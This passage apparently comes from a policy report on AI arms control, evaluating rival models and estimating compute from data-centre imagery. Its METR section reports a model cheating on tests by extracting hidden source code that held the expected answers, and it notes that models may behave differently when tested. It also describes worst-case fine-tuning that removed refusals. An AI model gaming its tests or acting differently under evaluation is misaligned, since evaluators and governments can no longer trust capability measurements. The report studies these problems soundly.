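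A government also cannot be sure what its rival has already stolen. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into critical American infrastructure that went undetected for years until 2023. Secrecy within a government adds to this uncertainty, because policy analysts cannot fully check what their own intelligence agencies claim to know. A government that believes it is ahead may be keeping its model secret from its allies and its own analysts while its rival has a copy.

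Even a real technical lead might not win a war. Systems that work well in controlled tests can fail when an enemy is trying to defeat them, and both sides would be using new weapons and tactics. For example, an army's logistics model might plan perfectly until a rival fed it false reports of broken railway track.

Drexler also sees a danger in certainty. A state that proved its superiority could make itself a target, because a rival convinced it was losing the race could see this as a threat to its existence and respond with extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. He mentions a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck data centres over hundreds of kilometres without directly harming people. The losing state might gamble that the leader would retaliate only in kind.

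Uncertainty can also protect by giving a government good reason not to try a first strike that might fail. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help states hide and deceive as well as search, so an attacker could not be confident of finding all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. This differs from the uncertainty in Debs and Monteiro's work, where a government may strike because it doesn't know whether its rival is about to overtake it.

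Drexler therefore wants states to keep the uncertainties that stabilise relations and resolve the others. He favours "structured transparency", in which rivals confirm agreed facts about a weapon's capabilities and limits without seeing how it works. This would help a state show that its model could not track nuclear launchers, but it is harder to apply to a model that can be retrained in a week. Drexler also gives no method for deciding in advance which uncertainties are stabilising, and rivals may disagree. The leader might think that doubts about its model deter an attack, while the laggard sees them as a reason to prepare one.

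### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using rivals' fear of falling behind to restrain them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could quickly develop new weapons and perhaps undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close to success.

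They think states could carry out the threat. Leading developers depend on very large data centres that give off a lot of heat and would be hard to bury. Security is lax at most of the companies, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but here the rival would act beforehand to stop the project. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

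This scheme works only if states can see each other's projects. A state cannot threaten a project it doesn't know about, and it may attack too early if it misjudges a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on steps of escalation, and accept inspections of data centres. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a threat. This is almost the opposite of advising states to stay ahead and stay silent, although both positions start from the belief that a lead could be decisive.

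According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND object that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its hostile intentions. But slowing a rival achieves less than deterring it, and a state might also spend heavily on protection simply because it feared attack.

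David Abecassis argues that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, this would take months to years. They add that inspections could support earlier limits if that time proved too short for rivals to respond. They also defend some vagueness about what would provoke sabotage, noting that the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response.

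Jason Ross Arnold stresses how poorly states can observe one another's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this uncertainty raises the odds of conflict, but say it would do so in any race for superintelligence, with or without their proposal. That is a fair answer to the charge that they created the problem, but it doesn't show that a government would accept the inspections they need if those inspections made its data centres easier to sabotage. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade reluctant states, because few would adopt verification without a strong reason.

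The threat also works only against projects that need large installations. Bombing or hacking a data centre could interrupt a very large training run, but the army's logistics model can run on a few chips, and a spare copy is easy to hide. To prevent a particular military adaptation, a rival would have to find every copy of the model or persuade the army not to adapt it.

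## How much testing reveals about a model that a rival can fine-tune

A state worried about how a rival might adapt a model has the best chance of learning how far the adaptation could go when the model is open-weight, because the state's testers can fine-tune a copy without waiting for an agreement on mutual testing. Private models require other methods. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain have published tests of several Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI has fine-tuned one of its own models as an attacker might. Even with this much access, testers learn more about what a model can do than about the most that somebody else could get it to do.

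### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's score depends on the testers' elicitation, from instructions and tools to further training. Let S(a) be the score after someone has adapted the model in a particular way, a. A government negotiating a limit wants to know

C = the highest S(a) among all the adaptations that the rival could carry out

Testers try a few adaptations of the model and report the best result. Unless luck or a flaw in the test inflated that score, the model can be adapted to perform at least that well. If the testers fail to produce a capability, a rival might still produce it with an adaptation they did not try.

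Suppose two states agree that neither army will use a model that can find more than 60 percent of the mobile missile launchers in a set of satellite images. State A downloads a model from a company in state B. With a simple instruction, the model finds 28 percent of the launchers. Better instructions and a tool for enlarging parts of an image raise this to 35 percent. After A's engineers fine-tune the model on 1,000 labelled images of A's own launchers, it finds 52 percent, still below the limit.

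B's army may have far more images, because its satellites have photographed A's launchers for ten years. The benefit depends on how quickly the model improves with more data. In the table, each tenfold increase in images reduces the share of missed launchers by either a tenth (slow improvement) or a quarter (fast improvement). All the numbers are invented.

| Who adapts the model | Training images | Launchers found, slow improvement | Launchers found, fast improvement |
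|---|---|---|---|
| A, simple instruction | 0 | 28% | 28% |
| A, better instructions and a tool | 0 | 35% | 35% |
| A, fine-tuning | 1,000 | 52% | 52% |
| B's army, fine-tuning | 10,000 | 57% | 64% |
| B's army, fine-tuning | 100,000 | 61% | 73% |

Given A's result of 52 percent, B's army could be on either side of the limit. A can reduce the uncertainty by training copies of the model on 250, 500 and 1,000 images and measuring how fast the misses decline. But to extend that trend to B's army, A has to guess how many images B has. It also has to assume that B's images resemble A's and that B's engineers have no better method.

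### The software around the model

Testers can get very different scores from the same weights by changing the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a standard test made up of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for OpenAI's leading model under two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other.

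The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (approximate cost) |
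|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the run cost less. A tester who had only the Standard harness could have tried every effort setting and still missed more than a third of the available score.

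ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with its own developer's tools. Arms control needs both because two governments applying a common limit would want identical test conditions, but an army would use whichever software worked best.

OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after the company changed how the harness handled memory. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept losing what it had learned about the game. OpenAI has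 an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large effect from similar changes.

OpenAI could find the fault because it knew how it had trained the model. A foreign government that downloads a rival's model may not know which settings work best for the model, and even a small detail can affect test scores. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model on mathematics, it used a short prompt, recommended by the developer, that told the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

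Differences between harnesses can also mislead people who compare models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the gain was about 55 percentage points instead of 92. That is still very large, but an intelligence agency that made the same mistake about a rival's model would considerably overstate the rival's progress.

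### Disagreement over what counts as a success

Scores can be too high as well as too low. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

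In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task, as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

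| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was less uncertain, with a time horizon of 162 minutes and a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

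If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply under METR's usual method and violate the treaty under the other two. Compliance would be uncertain even under the usual method, because its interval includes 24 hours. Each government could defend the method that suited it. METR's choice makes sense for measuring ordinary software work, since a programmer who steals the answer has not written the program. But a government worried about cyberattacks might reasonably count finding hidden source code as a capability.

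METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning. A rival government would normally have none of this help, and would have less reason to trust anything the company did supply. Models may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, which makes both good and bad results harder to interpret.

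### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Few published studies try to find out how capable an adversary could make a model by fine-tuning it. OpenAI conducted one before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing only the released version would be inadequate, because malicious users could train it further. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model with its advanced training methods and did not release the fine-tuned versions.

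Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, consider an adversary that has technical experts, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version of the released model that almost never refused a request and was about as capable as the original. Their results show that a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. On one test about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored above the approximate human expert baseline of 20 percent.

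The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyber operations. In biology, they trained it on specialised questions and on searching the web, and its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the training data targeted that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model that was not open-weight, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was about as good as o3 on average.

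Fine-tuning for cyber operations had little effect. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. Its score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles rose slightly, which could have been chance. Without hints, o3 and every version of the model failed every exercise in a set of simulated networks. The team tried several other ways to improve performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

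Many of the failures came from the model managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work independently, so training on a few hundred more puzzles added little. Fine-tuning is likely to help more when the new data contain knowledge the model lacks, such as an army's records of depots and railway lines that no public dataset covers. The small gain in hacking is therefore weak evidence about what the army in the logistics example could achieve.

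OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The group's conclusion is some of the best evidence available that a model could not be made dangerous in a particular way, because OpenAI knew the model and had better training methods than most adversaries. However, OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, and the results contributed to its decision to release it.

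Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the model. Their training data were limited in size and variety and included no real zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker), though a state's cyber command may have a private collection of them. The tools were simple, and the team did not restore the hazardous biological texts that OpenAI had removed from the pre-training data. A state could also spend more than the study assumed.

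Repeated attempts could also help. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them at least once. Someone searching for flaws in publicly available code could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested Chinese models since 2025. That September, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release,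 but behind the leading American ones.

CAISI now combines the results of many tests into a single figure, using a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts θ to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solved it half the time.

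A single figure is convenient for comparing general models, but it can hide a military model's most important ability. The formula assumes that a more capable model is more likely to succeed at every task. A model that an army has fine-tuned to find missile launchers might be mediocre at mathematics and programming, so its overall figure would make it look harmless.

CAISI also measures the gap in months, by finding which earlier American model performed about as well. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The estimates differ widely.

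| Tests used | How far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report | About 2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | Below a model released 7 months earlier |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |

Part of the difference comes from who chooses the tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. Some of the tests are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent.

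Z.ai similarly claimed that its GLM-5.2 model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two recent Anthropic models. CAISI measured the model at 42 percent on PortBench, far below the 60 percent that the older Opus 4.6 scored.

AISI's study is more specialised. It used 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that normally require more than ten years of experience. Models had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

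GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model that AISI had tested. On the short tasks, it performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and on the network, it performed as well as one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

These studies mostly measure the models as released and provide little evidence about what fine-tuning could add. AISI did not try to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Nobody can be sure the underestimate is slight without attempting the fine-tuning. CAISI likewise did not test any version with its built-in safeguards removed.

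AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls partway through the network because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. This matters for estimating what a rival could add, because better software around the model might fix the planning problem but not the lack of skill. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave and how secure they are.

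Low prices also make repeated attempts easier. AISI calculated that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, so a test with ten runs may understate what a persistent user would achieve.

### One success in ten

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a single success can establish about a model's abilities. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, on The Last Ones ten times. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the entire attack in one run. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

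The average would not have justified that conclusion, and the testers could easily have missed the successful run. If the true success rate is 10 percent, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. After ten failures, a tester could say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate was below about 26 percent. After 100 failures, that upper limit would be about 3 percent. More runs reduce the role of luck, but they don't show what would happen with other software or after fine-tuning.

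The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The model never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. This is good evidence that the released version of Kimi K3 was much weaker than those models at this kind of work, but it doesn't show how a version would perform if a military cyber unit had trained it on its own collection of exploits.

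Even the successful attack is limited evidence. The simulated network has no active defenders, contains a route that its designers deliberately left open, and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Testers therefore need a further argument to show that a model that succeeds in the simulation can also succeed against a well-defended target.

Qian, a GovAI researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet many Americans still talk as if China were catching up or winning. They wonder whether benchmarks leave something out, or whether China has a secret advantage. Qian thinks this anxiety leads people to overreact to selective evidence. The doubt is reasonable, since no score can rule out a better private version. But a government that always reasons this way will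 never consider its lead large enough, because another test would not remove the doubt.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In at least one reported case, researchers tied to a rival's armed forces adapted an open-weight model for military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned an early version of Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They had described the work in a paper that June.

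Meta said that such military use violated its terms, but it had no practical way to stop people who had already downloaded the model. A Meta executive doubted that so few records could have added much. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters found no confirmation that the military had put the tool into service.

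Fine-tuning is only part of what Hickey calls *convertibility costs*, which also include connecting a model to military hardware and making it work with existing defence systems. The Llama case provides no evidence about those other costs.

American testers could have fine-tuned the same Llama model, but not on the same 100,000 records. Outsiders knew about the project only because its developers published a paper, and an army that wanted to keep such a project secret would not publish one.

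Civilian companies also fine-tune foreign models, so a state cannot treat the practice as a sign of military intent. The Decoder reports that Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built its own coding model by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight one.

### What a treaty could require tests to show

Tests can support some of the claims that a treaty might depend on much better than others.

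| Claim | What testing can establish |
|---|---|
| This model can do X | Strong support from one genuine success that others can repeat |
| The released version rarely does X under stated conditions | Good support from many failed attempts |
| A skilled team with a stated budget and stated data could not make it do X | Limited support from a serious fine-tuning effort that fails |
| The rival's army could not make it do X | Almost none, because the army may have better data and methods |

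Governments could use the first kind of claim as a trigger. They might agree that once any member shows that an open-weight model can complete a certain kind of cyberattack, all members will warn the operators of their power grids and hospitals. The other members could repeat the demonstration on their own copies, and no government would have to reveal a military model. Members would still have to agree in advance on what counts as cheating, or they could have a dispute like the one over the three time horizons.

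A limit on what a rival could achieve is harder to write. States could set the limit for testing well below the level they fear, to leave a margin for fine-tuning. In the launcher example, A fears a model that finds 60 percent of its launchers, and B's army may have 100,000 images. If the model improves slowly with more data, A should worry about any model that finds 51 percent after A's own fine-tuning. If it improves quickly, A should worry about one that finds only 29 percent. The lower limit would protect A better, but B would have good reason to object to it because it might also apply to models that companies had built to map farms or count lorries.

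A finding that a model could not do something also becomes less useful as newer models appear, because an army can download and fine-tune a better model instead of improving the old one. In August 2025, every version of gpt-oss failed OpenAI's tests on simulated networks. Less than a year later, Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish within days, completed AISI's tests. The two sets of tests used different networks, so the results are not directly comparable. A treaty that relied on such findings would need new tests for every important release, and an army could begin fine-tuning a new model before the testers had finished.

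## How well states can estimate models they cannot reach

If a laboratory or an armed force keeps a model to itself, other states can still estimate its capability indirectly. They can photograph the building where the developer may have trained the model, estimate how much electricity the building can use, and work out how many chips that would power. From the number of chips they can estimate the size of a training run, and from that the model's capability, though each step adds error.

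### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates the size of data centres mostly from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that modern AI chips give off so much heat that most sites need large cooling units outdoors. An analyst counts the units and their fans and calculates

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

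IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, the estimate from the cooling towers was 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But Epoch's analysts once mistook condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside.

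Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at about 946 MW. Colossus 2 was the largest operating site in September 2026, but Amazon's New Carlisle site had passed it by November. Epoch thinks about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between 676 and 1,324 MW.

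The next step is to divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If the whole site uses Nvidia's GB200 servers, each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the other equipment, so 946 MW would support about 453,000 chips. Each chip performs like 2.53 of Nvidia's older H100s, so the site would be equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s.

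A comparison with China gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, an American site, which implies that Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.16 million H100s.

Estimates also depend on the type of chip. Horinger has 170 MW of IT power and runs on Huawei's less efficient chips. With the same computing power per megawatt, a 946 MW site would be equivalent to only about 450,000 H100s, so confusing the two kinds of chip would make an estimate wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch seldom knows for certain which chips a site contains and usually infers the type from what the owner has recently acquired. Its analysts decided that one Horinger building was in use because its fans were moving and cars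 were parked in front.

All this assumes that the analyst has found the site. In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

### From chips to a training run

Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The total for a training run is

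training computation = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100's peak speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses for these comparisons. Outsiders may know this from a data sheet, but they usually don't know how many of a site's chips worked on one model or for how long. A data centre can run many jobs at once. The owner may also rent it out, possibly in secret. Epoch, for example, lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers can use many of these machines remotely, so a site's location does not show which country is using it.

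The table follows the calculation for Colossus 2. The shares and durations are invented, and every column assumes that the chips achieve 30 percent of their peak speed.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 0.82 million | 1.15 million | 1.60 million |
| Share of the site used for one model | 25% | 50% | 100% |
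| Length of the training run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Training computation | 0.63 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The high estimate is about 16 times the low one. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true value is probably nearer the middle. Error in measuring the power accounts for only a factor of 2 in this range, and the remaining factor of 8 comes from not knowing how the owner used the site.

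### From computation to capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. They relate capability C to training computation F by

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. The estimated average k across three families of Llama models is 0.168. At that value, the 16-fold uncertainty about computation translates to about 0.46 units, or ten months of progress at the leading developers' pace. Using the lowest or highest estimate of k instead would change this to seven or twelve months.

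That is tolerable for some purposes, but it assumes that outsiders know b, even though developers keep their methods secret. Figures from Epoch AI show how much methods can matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 146 on Epoch's capabilities index, a later version of the same kind of scale. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 120 times as much, and scores 147. A rival that judged the models by training computation alone would have expected a much larger difference in scores.

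The comparison is imperfect because Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative and DeepSeek released its model five months later, when better methods were available. But GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4 and scored 150 with less than a seventh of the computation, though that estimate is also speculative.

### How much a year of better methods adds

Developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. If this efficiency gain is threefold, a run that needed 90 days last year needs 30 days on the same chips this year. Researchers disagree widely about how large the gain is.

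The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls a 2024 estimate of about threefold algorithmic progress a year the canonical one. That estimate covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, whereas the post finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, but their results range from no gain to fiftyfold.

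The estimates partly measure different things. MIRI's post estimates how little computation a later developer needs to match a level that somebody else has already reached, and it includes post-training. A developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the computation. A military laboratory trying to match a rival's public model can use such shortcuts, but a laboratory working beyond the best public models cannot.

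The data are also poor. Some estimates fit a line through a handful of models, which occasionally gives absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year. Others assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The newsletter's author admits to making this assumption in an earlier paper and says the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than that paper found. The author's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

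The central run in the example used half of Colossus 2, equivalent to about 570,000 H100s, for 90 days. The next table shows how many H100s a developer would need later to reach the same capability in 90 days.

| Efficiency gain each year | H100-equivalents after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 190,000 | 63,000 |
| 6× | 95,000 | 16,000 |
| 10× | 57,000 | 5,700 |
| 60× | 9,500 | 160 |

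Suppose the rival sees no change at the site and wants to know what a new run there could achieve. Researchers multiply a run's computation by the efficiency gain to get its *effective computation*. After one year, the low estimate is 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP with a threefold gain, and the high estimate is 5.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP with a 60-fold gain. The range has grown from 16-fold to more than 300-fold, even though no chips were added.

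The uncertainty about capability grows less than these numbers suggest. Ho and colleagues infer large efficiency gains when extra computation seems to help little, because better methods must then explain more of the progress. But in that case, a large efficiency gain also adds less capability. They estimate that a developer with a fixed amount of computation would gain between 0.1 and 0.5 units in a year. An intelligence agency may therefore estimate capability better by extending its past trend than by calculating it from the number of chips.

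### What public models reveal about private ones

Outsiders can start their estimates from a country's public models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Epoch also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

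Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's conclusion that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. That conclusion is compatible with the four-month lag on Epoch's index, because a small difference in score may still take months to close. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, which is almost twice as large on private ones. If that applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be nearer eight months.

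These figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they don't show how far a laboratory's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells. If a laboratory kept its best model private for six months and progress continued at 0.55 units a year, outsiders would underestimate that model's capability by about 0.28 units, half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A longer delay, or faster progress inside the laboratory, would increase the error.

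Developers have models that the public has not seen. Epoch's records include pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, which is listed without a score. OpenAI also kept its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private. Outsiders know about these systems because the companies disclosed them or let somebody test them, and an army has much less reason to do either.

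Companies have become less open about how much computation they used to train their models, even those on sale. Epoch's data from May 2026 contain no estimate of training computation for three leading closed models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but do contain one for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January. An American analyst can therefore know more about the training of a Chinese open-weight model than about that of an American closed model. This makes it harder to keep the formula for b up to date, since it needs recent models whose capability and computation are both known.

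### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

American policymakers had counted on their lead over China as a strategic buffer, according to Business Today. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, only four months earlier. Epoch described R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. In February R1 briefly matched the best American system, according to Stanford's report.

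Outsiders had underestimated how much capability DeepSeek could get from the computation it used for training. They had not simply failed to count its chips, because a few weeks earlier the company had published the number of GPU hours it used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1. Epoch's figures show how far methods had improved. The May 2025 version of R1 scores 142 on Epoch's index after an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, while GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 after about five times as much.

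People still disagree about what R1 showed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that it did not fully catch up with closed models on a set of machine-learning tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, go further, saying that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people did use the open models of summer 2026 for it. DeepSeek's full resources are uncertain too, because the cost it published was incomplete.

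R1 surprised people even though DeepSeek had published its main training figures and then gave away the model. If a military laboratory had made the same advance, its rivals might have learned of it only when the army used the model.

### What spies, purchases, staff and copied outputs add

A spy or a whistleblower can supply facts that satellites can't observe. In the Colossus 2 example, someone who reported how many chips the run used and for how long would remove the factor of 8 and leave only the factor of 2 from the power estimate. A stolen test report would make the calculation unnecessary, although its scores would still be a lower bound.

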